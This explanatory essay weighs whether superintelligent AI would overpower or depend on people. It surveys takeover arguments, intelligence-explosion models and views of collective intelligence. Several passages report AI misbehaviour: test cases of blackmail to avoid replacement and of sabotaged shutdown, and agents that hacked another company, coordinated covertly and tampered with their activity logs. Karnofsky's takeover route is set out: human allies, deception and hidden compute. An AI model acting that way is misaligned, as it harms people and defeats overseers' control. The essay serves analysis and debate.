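# Would Superintelligent AI Overpower People or Depend on Them?

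## The question and its terms

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. People who expect engineers to build one disagree about what will happen to human contributions along the way. Some argue that such a system would take power and discard people because it would have no use for them. Others hold that intelligence grows by connection, so an advanced system would keep drawing on whatever humans add. A less dramatic possibility, which fits neither view well, is that people remain part of the system and keep contributing for a while but lose their say over its direction.

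In 2015 the website Edge asked a group of scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Chris Anderson's answer, *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular* (2015), is about a page long and contains the case for connection in its simplest form. Anderson is the curator of the TED conferences, not an AI researcher, and his essay contains no data. It is valuable because he states the steps of his argument openly.

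Anderson starts from the claim that humans took over the planet because they can model the future and act to bring about the one they have modelled, even though they are not the strongest or fastest species. If somebody builds a machine with far more of this ability, he thinks it incredibly unlikely that Homo sapiens will still be the dominant intelligence in a thousand years. He leaves open how the transition will go and accepts that it could be violent. He grants that in many scenarios superintelligence removes people as unpleasantly as modern humans presumably removed the Neanderthals.

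Then he turns to connection. Intelligence, in his view, does not reach its full power in small units, and every added connection or resource can expand it. A society can be smarter than a person. A website becomes far more useful once Google links it to a million others. By that logic, Anderson concludes, intelligent machines would tap the unique contributions that humans make and would not destroy the people who make them. (The researchers James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas have since developed a related argument.)

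He admits that this future is uncomfortable. He imagines a hybrid intelligence that asks people to have children gene-edited to be more creative and less aggressive, and people who fondly remember when they owned their time. He also concedes that the distinctive human contribution "will gradually fade", and adds that people may not care by then.

That concession weakens the argument more than Anderson seems to notice. If connection protects people because each of them contributes something, the argument gives a machine no reason to keep anyone once their contributions have faded, and the essay contains no other reason.

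Even if more connections make a mind more powerful, it doesn't follow that a machine will connect itself to humans, because it could connect to other machines instead. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, multiplies three yearly growth rates: about 1.5 times for computing power per dollar, 2.5 times for investment in computing hardware, and 3 times for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, rounded down to 10 in the report. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by ten billion, enough in principle to replace each copy of an AI system running today with more copies than there are people. Those copies could also share what they learn much faster than people can talk. The report stresses that each rate is uncertain, and larger models might use much of the extra computing power. But if anything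 like this happens, Anderson's conclusion depends heavily on his word "unique", because people would have to add something that another billion copies would not.

The opposing answer is that a system better than people at everything has no lasting reason to keep them. People occupy land and use energy that the system could put to its own purposes, and they might try to switch it off. Neither answer requires the system to hate people. Let S stand for what the system achieves alone, T for what it achieves together with people, and c for what it loses in resources and risk by keeping them. A system that pursues only its own results has a reason to keep people as long as T − S is greater than c. Anderson's side holds that T stays well above S, while the other side holds that T − S shrinks towards zero and c does not.

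Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence as the point where T equals S, meaning that the system alone performs virtually the same as the system together with a large group of humans. They call this "human obsolescence" but set it aside, partly because the name is misleading. Even a system to which people can add no cognitive work, they argue, still needs humans to direct it towards results that humans find worthwhile. This is a fair point about a system that serves people. But the need for human direction doesn't protect people from a system that pursues something else, because such a system doesn't need its results to be worthwhile to anybody.

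### Definitions

The definition of superintelligence in the opening sentence follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom and does not specify how far the system must exceed human performance. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, speaks of AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that no technical threshold is universally accepted. Genewein and colleagues compare the system with organizations. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster. They limit the technology to 2010 so that the hypothetical experts cannot build a superintelligence to solve the problem. A program that is superhuman only at the board game Go does not qualify, but millions of copies of an AI working as a collective can count as one superintelligent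 system.

Whether a superintelligence would need people depends partly on the definition. A system could outperform every individual human but not a whole research field, in which case large groups of people would still have something to offer it. Under the stricter definition, they would have nothing to offer it on purely cognitive tasks. Under either definition, a superintelligence would still face the limits of physics and computation.

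An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. A misaligned AI system is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Takeover means that AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive. Integration means that AI systems and people work as parts of one larger system that uses contributions from both.

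Takeover and integration can happen together, because integration concerns who contributes and takeover concerns who decides. People could work inside a system run by AI, just as employees work for companies they do not control. Not every loss of control is a takeover. If people gladly hand over their decisions, as Anderson half expects, they have not lost control against their wishes. People could also lose influence without a coup through gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces them step by step in the economy, culture and government.

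### Need, survival and power

Writers on this subject often run together three claims:

- AI needs human contributions.
- AI keeps humans alive.
- Humans keep power.

Whether an AI needs people, whether most people survive, and whether people have power over it are separate questions. Suppose an AI system runs the world's chip factories and power stations but still needs 10,000 technicians for repairs that its robots cannot manage. That need gives it no reason to feed the other eight billion people. Now suppose it feeds everyone anyway, perhaps because its developers gave it a lasting concern for human life, or because producing food takes very few of its resources. Everyone survives, but nobody can inspect its plans, replace it or change what the factories make.

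People could hold power over a system that doesn't need them, as long as it reliably obeys them. Even if it doesn't obey them, they could survive alongside it if it cares about them.

The considerable evidence that AI needs people therefore does not by itself settle the larger dispute. Whether that need would ensure people's survival depends on how many people the system needs and for how long. The need would give people power only if they could withhold what they supply, and do so together. The technicians in the example could in theory stop work and demand a say for everyone, but the system could pay them well or threaten them one at a time. Anderson argues that people would survive because AI needs them, but his passages on gene-edited children and lost free time come close to conceding that they would have no power.

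### Four kinds of dependence

An AI system depends on people when it does worse, or stops, without something they supply. Their contributions fall roughly into four kinds: knowledge and data, judgement, physical work, and permission. Much confusion comes from treating the need for all four as a single quantity that shrinks at one rate.

Knowledge and data include the text on which developers train a model and the things practitioners know but have never written down. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on November 22, 2026 that AI no longer lacks the raw intelligence to outperform people. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he thinks it now mainly lacks knowledge of particular fields, context and know-how, along with technical setup. This is the opinion of an executive whose company builds such systems. If he is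 right, what is missing is largely in people's heads and firms' records, though AI systems might still acquire it. Genewein and colleagues think AI developers may overcome a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by training systems on data the systems generate themselves by interacting with simulations and the real world.

Judgement here means deciding which problems deserve work, which approach looks promising and whether a result is any good. A system might have all the relevant knowledge and still choose badly among ten thousand possible experiments. This sense is easily confused with people's judgement about what they themselves want. A more capable system does not obviously make people redundant for that second kind of judgement, as long as it is trying to serve them, but a misaligned system could do without it from the start.

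Physical work covers building, repairing and supplying the machines on which AI runs. Superintelligence by either definition above mainly concerns cognitive performance, so a system could qualify without being able to do physical work. Genewein and colleagues leave robotics forecasts out of their report, but note that the scale of AI's interfaces with the physical world will matter greatly. A superintelligence may therefore need people for physical work for some years after it stops needing human thought, or it may quickly design good robots. How long it needs people for physical work determines when AI becomes self-sufficient, meaning that it has enough chips, power and robots to keep running and multiplying if every human died.

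Permission differs from the other items on the list because it adds nothing to what the system can do. People supply it by not stopping the system: they grant access, sign contracts, pass laws and leave the power on. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Training and evaluation could not continue without the company's consent. A system's dependence on permission can end because people give up their control or because the system gets around them. During a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, AI agents found an unexpected way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into another company's servers for days. They had no permission to do this, and they had no power stations, chip factories or robots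 of their own.

So the four kinds of dependence can end in any order. A system that can act without human permission but still needs human technicians is in a weak position and has a reason to bargain or hide. If robots and self-generated data replace human labor and data first, and the need for permission ends last, people might keep control of machines that need nothing else from them, for as long as the controls hold. The two cases call for different precautions, even though AI "still depends on people" in both.

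### Why the question became practical in late 2026

When Anderson wrote, all this was speculation about a distant future. By the end of 2026, AI systems were speeding up the research that produces their successors. METR, a nonprofit research organization, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026, after an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports.

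Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more of it. After accounting for those purchases, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. Even that smaller share would be a notable change in AI research, whose products might also end the need for human knowledge and physical work.

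Also in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. Two independent groups announced "full confidence" in the proof's 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, though further scrutiny was still to come. Many mathematicians took it as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines discover together what neither could alone. It does look like integration. Alpöge supplied a way to adapt a proof from 1969, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he credits Claude with the crucial steps, writes that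 it "far outpaced me" near the end, and admits that he is not yet expert in the parts it worked out. Nobody has reported what Claude would have managed without him, so the size of T − S here is unknown.

At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, as Constantin (2026) reported on November 30 in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their reason concerns power rather than survival or need. Even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, OpenAI warns, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The company would let the limits change as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow, and would leave society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

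## The theoretical argument that superintelligence would take power

OpenAI's warning that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control restates an old worry. Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument that he and others have built up has five premises:

1. AI systems can become far more capable than people.
2. A system's intelligence does not settle its goals.
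3. Most goals give a capable system reasons to gain power.
4. Training may leave a system with goals its developers did not intend.
5. A large enough lead over people makes takeover feasible.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should think that a developer who trains a sufficiently capable system might create an agent that wants power as a means to some other goal and can take it. The claims about goals and power are philosophical, experiments can test the claim about training, and the claims about capability and takeover are forecasts. Good evidence for one premise therefore does little to support the others.

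### Capability beyond the human level

The argument that machines can surpass human abilities starts from hardware. The skull limits the size of a human brain, and nobody can copy an expert, but developers can enlarge a computer, speed it up and run many copies of the same trained system. Programs also already beat every human at some tasks.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly objected in a 2017 essay that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence is not a single quantity. He thinks minds consist of many abilities that trade off against one another. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it put several thousand acorns, and nobody can rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla on one scale. Kelly expects AI to exceed people in many respects without any one system doing everything better, just as no single machine, after 200 years of industry, beats an average person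 at every physical task.

The argument for takeover can hold even if intelligence has no single scale, as long as AI is better than people at the activities through which anyone gains power. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recounts Bostrom's candidates for these activities in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*: research on better AI, hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning and inventing weapons. A collection of specialized systems could do all of these. Kelly's own comparison supports this, because machines together took over most heavy work without any one machine outdoing a laborer at everything.

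Kelly's point about measurement is stronger. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example from chess in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The same chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Later evidence counts against Kelly's further claim that nothing showed AI performance growing exponentially. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks lasting seconds.

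### Goals and power

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to ends. For example, a programmer who reverses the scoring in a chess program gets a program that searches just as deeply for ways to lose. Some philosophers would object that a mind that reasons well enough will discover what is morally right and act on it. A defender of the thesis can reply that a system might know what is right and not care. But the thesis is only about what is possible, and gives no reason to think that dangerous goals are likely.

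The claim about power goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that very different AI systems would develop similar drives. Bostrom developed this idea and called it instrumental convergence. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paper clips will both achieve more if they keep running, have more computers and energy, and stop anyone from rewriting their goals. Power over people helps with all of this, because people own the computers and can switch them off.

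Steven Pinker, a psychologist, answered the same Edge question as Anderson in 2015 and argued that such fears project the psychology of ambitious men onto machines. In his view, people evolved a taste for dominance because their ancestors competed with one another, and engineers have no need to build that taste into a computer. He also says that being smart is different from wanting something, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. His objection works well against anyone who expects a proud or vengeful machine, but less well against Omohundro, who derives power-seeking from planning and assumes no taste for dominance. It is still an open question whether real AI systems plan as consistently and as far ahead as Omohundro's derivation requires.

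Even for such a planner, a reason to seek power can lose to other reasons. Suppose a system expects results worth V if it goes on cooperating, W if it seizes power and succeeds, and L if it tries and fails, and suppose its chance of success is p. A system that cares only about results will try when

pW + (1 − p)L > V.

Suppose a successful takeover is worth W = 100 to an AI system, a failed attempt L = 0, and not trying V = 50. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is better than even. If people already give the system most of what it wants, so that V = 95, the chance must be above 95%. Instrumental convergence makes it plausible that W exceeds V for many goals, but doesn't establish by how much. A system whose only task is to book a flight gains almost nothing from owning a power station, and some systems might get nearly as much by trading with people as by seizing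 power.

Dependence on people also keeps W low, because even a successful seizure is worth little if the power stations would stop without human technicians. Someone who accepts the argument that superintelligence would take power should therefore expect a well-informed system to cooperate while it depends on people.

### What training leaves behind

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behavior they like and adjusting the system until it produces more of it. They cannot write a goal into it directly. During training, a system whose goal is to help people and a system whose goal is to get their approval may behave identically, because help usually earns approval. Their behavior could differ later, when the second system finds a way to get approval without helping.

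Some tests have produced the kind of behavior the argument predicts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer. In another test, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. These tests used artificial situations, so the results show that models can act to preserve themselves but give little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use. They also do not show that either model had a stable goal it would pursue for years.

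Much of the disagreement among experts is about training and control. Amadori and colleagues sort published opinions into three camps. One expects the first developer of superintelligence to dominate the world, and another expects humanity to lose control and probably die out. These two camps largely agree about how powerful the system would be but disagree about whether developers will find a reliable way to control it in time. The third camp expects AI to replace a great deal of human work but doubts that it could overturn the military and economic order, so it rejects the claim that takeover is feasible.

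### Takeover without a superhuman mind

Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. In Amadori and colleagues' version for states, AI first automates AI research, and the leading state's advantage grows because the better system also improves faster. That state then uses this advantage to develop new weapons, cyberattacks and automated factories until it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. An AI system acting for itself could follow the same path, but it would first have to gain control of the factories.

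Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity even if no single system were much smarter than a capable person. He draws on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing power needed to train and run a human-level AI. For a system that arrives around 2036, he assumes 10^30 calculations for training and 10^14 calculations per second to run each copy. The developer could therefore use the computing power that trained the system to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or to run several hundred million copies for a year each.

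That would be over 1,000 times the number of employees at Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the same hardware, until there were billions of them. Karnofsky's inputs are rough, but more recent figures support a similar conclusion. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's current computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

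Karnofsky accepts that a takeover would be harder because people could switch off the AIs' servers. The AIs would need property of their own where they could run computers safely, and he expects them to use people to get it. They could deceive or threaten people, or honestly promise to treat them well after a takeover. Human allies would then rent servers and buy land in their own names. The AIs might also exploit security holes to use a company's computers while making them appear to be doing the company's work. Most AIs would behave well in the meantime, much as people on the verge of revolution avoid hopeless attacks on their government.

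Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with one another, and asks whether they would succeed. His argument relies on huge numbers of AIs rather than superhuman intelligence, but it still depends on the claims about goals and training.

Coordination among AIs is less speculative than it was when he wrote. In the OpenAI test that ended with a hack of another company, Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. This was far from a shared plan to rule anyone, since they were working on tests that people had set them, but they still cooperated against their operator's rules.

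### Why speed matters

The faster AI improves, the shorter the period in which it needs people's knowledge and physical work. That period might last decades in a slow transition, but only a year or two in a fast one. Having decades could give people time to notice misbehavior while they were still able to correct it, and to use AI's dependence on them to demand lasting safeguards.

In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a fast transition. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, until "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

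Good's argument has a gap, because each machine might improve on the last by less and less. If the first improvement adds a half, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, the improvements can continue forever without their total ever exceeding one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a feedback loop does not necessarily produce runaway growth, because hardware, energy, data, experiments and human decisions can all limit it. Whether Good was right therefore depends on how the size of the improvements and the time they take change from one machine to the next.

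### When feedback becomes explosive

Let A stand for how efficiently AI turns computing power into research. The usual starting point is the equation

dA/dt = kA^r,

in which k is a constant and r determines the shape of the growth. If r = 1, growth is exponential and A doubles at regular intervals. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time, and A heads towards infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. With r = 2, k = 1 and a starting value of 1, for instance, the first doubling takes half a year, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so A passes every finite number before the year is over. As Ord notes, researchers generally don't expect this to happen literally. They expect the equation to describe part of the climb and then to fail.

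The value of r depends on two opposing forces. In a model by the economist Charles Jones from 1995, progress depends on the number of researchers L and on what they have already discovered:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, and β is above zero because good ideas get harder to find. Once AI does the research, the effective number of researchers, L, is the available computing power C times the efficiency A. Substituting this into the equation gives A the exponent 1 + λ − β, so r exceeds 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Progress then accelerates because the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the research.

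Historical data suggest that AI progress might accelerate once AI research is fully automated. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the returns to research effort. After full automation, progress would accelerate if these returns were above 1 and fade if they were below it. The central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If those returns persisted and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. Nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion in progress.

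The formula L = CA also treats researchers as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this implausible and separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from its efficiency at those tasks. This objection has little force against Karnofsky's argument, which assumes that each copy is as able as a highly paid professional, but it counts against any forecast that reaches superintelligence merely by multiplying today's systems.

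AI research also relies on chips and money from the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models a network of sectors connected by two kinds of feedback loop. Progress in one technology speeds up research in others, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. Higher output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

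Whether this happens depends on labor's share of income, how quickly research gets harder in each technology, and how many tasks AI has automated. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, the same economists put the threshold at 13% of tasks if AI automates every sector equally. Automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods. In one rough simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. An economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach a singularity.

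At a threshold of 13%, people would still be doing 87% of tasks when explosive growth became possible. This result depends on the model's Cobb-Douglas formula, which makes the strong assumption that plenty of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI does 13% of equally important tasks and its work increases a thousandfold. Output then rises by a factor of 1,000^0.13, or about 2.5, even if people do no more than before. If every product instead needed all tasks in fixed proportions, the extra AI work would add nothing, and human work would be scarce and valuable.

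Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but they show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Growth would then stay explosive only because AI keeps removing the bottlenecks that make people valuable.

### The time it takes to build a successor

These equations treat improvement as continuous, like interest that compounds at every instant. Ord objects that AI improves in steps, because someone has to design and train a system before it can help build the next one. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, there can be no singularity, however large the improvements, because only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period and each step adds a finite amount.

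Ord proves that growth reaches a singularity only if it meets two conditions. Capability must increase without limit over successive generations, and the generations must shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. A toy model by Ray Solomonoff from 1985 meets both conditions. In it, AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of the chips they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the generation times shrank more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum would grow without limit and there would be no singularity.

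Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI system might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but that would improve only a small part of the whole. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. Kelly reached a similar conclusion from the natural sciences, where experiments on living cells take time however clever the experimenter is. He ridicules the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress as "thinkism". *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that once research becomes fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits further acceleration.

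A transition without a singularity could still be very fast. Ord considers it plausible that progress will speed up from its human pace to a much faster but steady exponential rate, and later level off. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress at the human pace into each year. He also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether a singularity lies ahead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves for future work an empirical estimate, with economic feedback included, of its condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

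The slow cycles are mostly physical, so a fast transition would probably end the need for human researchers first. Forethought, the research organization that published Ord's paper, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. The new systems would run on chips that people had already made.

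### Rival systems

Several companies and governments will probably have powerful AI, and their systems might keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this does not help people if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to work together against them. The outcome then depends on the combined strength of the AIs compared with that of humanity.

This reply is weaker than the rest of his case, because AIs that don't share people's goals may not share one another's either. A system that expects to lose a struggle among AIs has a reason to side with people, who can offer it computers and legal protection. But rivalry protects people only if at least one strong system stays on their side, and AIs that hold each other in check could still agree to divide the world among themselves.

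Speed also affects the balance. Chan and colleagues cite a finding from May 2026 that models anyone can download trail the best private ones by about four months. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. But *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes a case in which organizations share improvements and AI progress feeds on itself across the whole field, though no single organization could sustain it alone. Progress could then keep accelerating without giving anyone a decisive lead, and a takeover would require the kind of coordination that Karnofsky assumes.

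### Usefulness before and after

The argument for takeover is compatible with people being useful at the start. In Karnofsky's scenario, people build the AIs and spread them through the economy because doing so is profitable, and some rent the servers where the AIs prepare to take over. An observer in those years would see AI drawing on human contributions, much as Anderson predicts.

For the same reason, good relations during the period of dependence are weak evidence about what comes later. A system that wants to help people will cooperate with them, but so will a misaligned system whose attempt at takeover would fail or leave it without electricity. Karnofsky, however, expects scattered incidents in which AIs cause trouble too early to succeed, and these would give people a chance to learn. If developers then trained away only the clumsy attempts, the remaining systems might be better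 at waiting until a takeover could succeed.

Once AI can replace what people supply, their past help gives a misaligned system no reason to keep them. People whose work stayed valuable might survive but still be defeated in Karnofsky's sense, which includes being killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. Any lasting protection would have to come from the system's goals, which is why the goals it acquires in training matter so much.

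## The theory that connected minds outperform isolated ones

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next leap in intelligence to come from a society of many minds, most of them artificial, in which people take part. They call the idea of a single titanic mind that lifts itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They also disagree with people who predict a takeover, who treat AI and humanity as two sides and ask which will be stronger. All three work with a Google research team called Paradigms of Intelligence. Their March essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, is only a few pages long, but it is the strongest current statement of the view that Anderson sketched in 2015.

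They argue that human intelligence is already a property of groups. Language let knowledge build up over generations, so no individual had to work it all out again, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, and the accounting system was in practice more intelligent than he was. Since earlier leaps in intelligence produced new kinds of society rather than better individual brains, they expect the next one to do the same.

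Language models fit this theory because developers train them on an enormous record of people communicating. Evans and colleagues conclude that developers will get more powerful AI by building richer societies that include both people and AI. They describe agents that handle a hard problem by copying themselves, giving each copy a part and merging the results. They also describe "centaurs", in which one person directs many agents, one AI serves many people, or many people work with many AIs.

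The theory's weak step is from "social" intelligence to "mixed" intelligence, in which humans and AI work together. It holds that humans "remain in the loop" but gives almost no reason why a society of AI agents would need them. Some of its own examples suggest the opposite. According to the theory, a courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, so an AI that fills a role better can take it over. Agents that copy themselves can also staff a whole society without recruiting anybody. Even the scribe, who belonged to a system smarter than he was, did not run it.

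Parts of the essay make more sense as a proposal than as a forecast. It proposes that governments use AI systems to audit those of companies, and that branches of government check one another in the same way, much like the separation of powers in the US constitution. Such institutions might keep people in control even after AI no longer needed their work. But that protection would come from the rules and have little to do with the superiority of connected minds.

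### Superintelligence as something people already have

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, holds that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a November 2025 talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave corporations, democracies and religions as examples, because they can do things no person can do alone. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as more capable than large organizations, so none of these examples would qualify under their definition.

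He argues that engineers who separate AI from people make it dangerous, because it loses the feedback that would keep it stable, and less useful, because it has no place in production. His example is kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing. Managers gave factory workers carefully chosen information about the whole process, and the workers then found ways to improve their own steps. Connection helped because the workers stood at the machines and noticed things that the managers could not see, so it is less clear what would happen in a factory where robots had better sensors than the workers.

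*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that language models can't be fully separated from people. It compares them with print, markets and bureaucracies, through which people use information that others have gathered. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. The model incompletely summarizes what they wrote, much as a price summarizes what buyers and sellers know. Without people to perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs and think of new goals, there would be nothing new to summarize.

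Farrell, Shalizi and their colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle do these things too, but in March 2025 they judged all such systems to be very far from it. That judgement soon became outdated. Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems have since generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI's agents have also hacked a company without being asked to. Farrell and Shalizi nevertheless restated their position in 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, where they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Their account explains well where language models' abilities came from. But a system can owe its abilities to people without needing anything more from them, just as an adult who has learned to read no longer needs a reading teacher.

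### When a group beats its members

The claim that groups outperform individuals has a mathematical side. Suppose n people guess a quantity whose true value is θ. Person i guesses s_i, and the average guess is c. Then

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(s_i − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(s_i − c)².

The left side is the group's squared error. On the right, the first term is the average squared error of its members and the second is the variance of their guesses. The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. To prove it, we write each s_i − θ as (s_i − c) + (c − θ), square it and take the average. The cross terms cancel because the deviations from c add up to zero.

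If the true value is 100 and two people guess 90 and 130, their squared errors are 100 and 900, with an average of 500. Their average guess, 110, has a squared error of 100. The difference, 400, is the variance of their guesses.

The theorem holds for any set of guesses, so the average guess is never worse than the average member, but it can easily be worse than the best member. Suppose the true value is 100, an AI system guesses 101 and a person guesses 130. Their average, 115.5, has a squared error of about 240, while the AI's own guess has a squared error of 1. The variance is large here only because the person is so far off. A system deciding whether to listen to people would compare the average with its own guess, and the theorem does not cover that comparison.

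In 2004 Page and the economist Lu Hong published a theorem that seems to. They summarized it as "diversity trumps ability". In their model a problem has a finite set of possible solutions, and a function V gives the value of each. Exactly one solution, x*, has the highest value. A problem-solver is a rule φ that starts from any solution x and moves to one that is at least as good, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x). Applying the same rule again changes nothing: φ(φ(x)) = φ(x). Hong and Page make three further assumptions:

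- Each solver gets stuck short of x* from at least one starting point.
- At every solution other than x*, at least one solver in the pool can move on.
- One solver has the best average result.

The solvers take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. The theorem is that, with probability one, there are numbers N and N₁, with N ≥ N₁, such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers outperforms a group made up of the N₁ best individual solvers from a random pool of N.

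The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), shows that the theorem proves little beyond what it assumes. Suppose there are six solvers, of which number 1 is the best, and fifty rolls of a die determine the first group. That group will almost certainly contain all six solvers, so by the second assumption it always finds x*. The second group is the best fifty solvers from 10,000 rolls. These will almost certainly be fifty copies of solver 1, who all get stuck wherever solver 1 does, so the first group does better. Thompson also found an error in the theorem, which holds only if every solution has a different value.

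Thompson objects that an employer who wanted to apply the result would need an army of clones of each job applicant. Her objection is convincing for people but less so for AI, since a developer can run a million copies of its best model and can choose whether to add a different one. But copies of an AI model are less rigid than the solvers in the theorem. They can start from different instructions, make random choices and share out the work. Thompson points out that the theorem does not allow copies to divide work intelligently.

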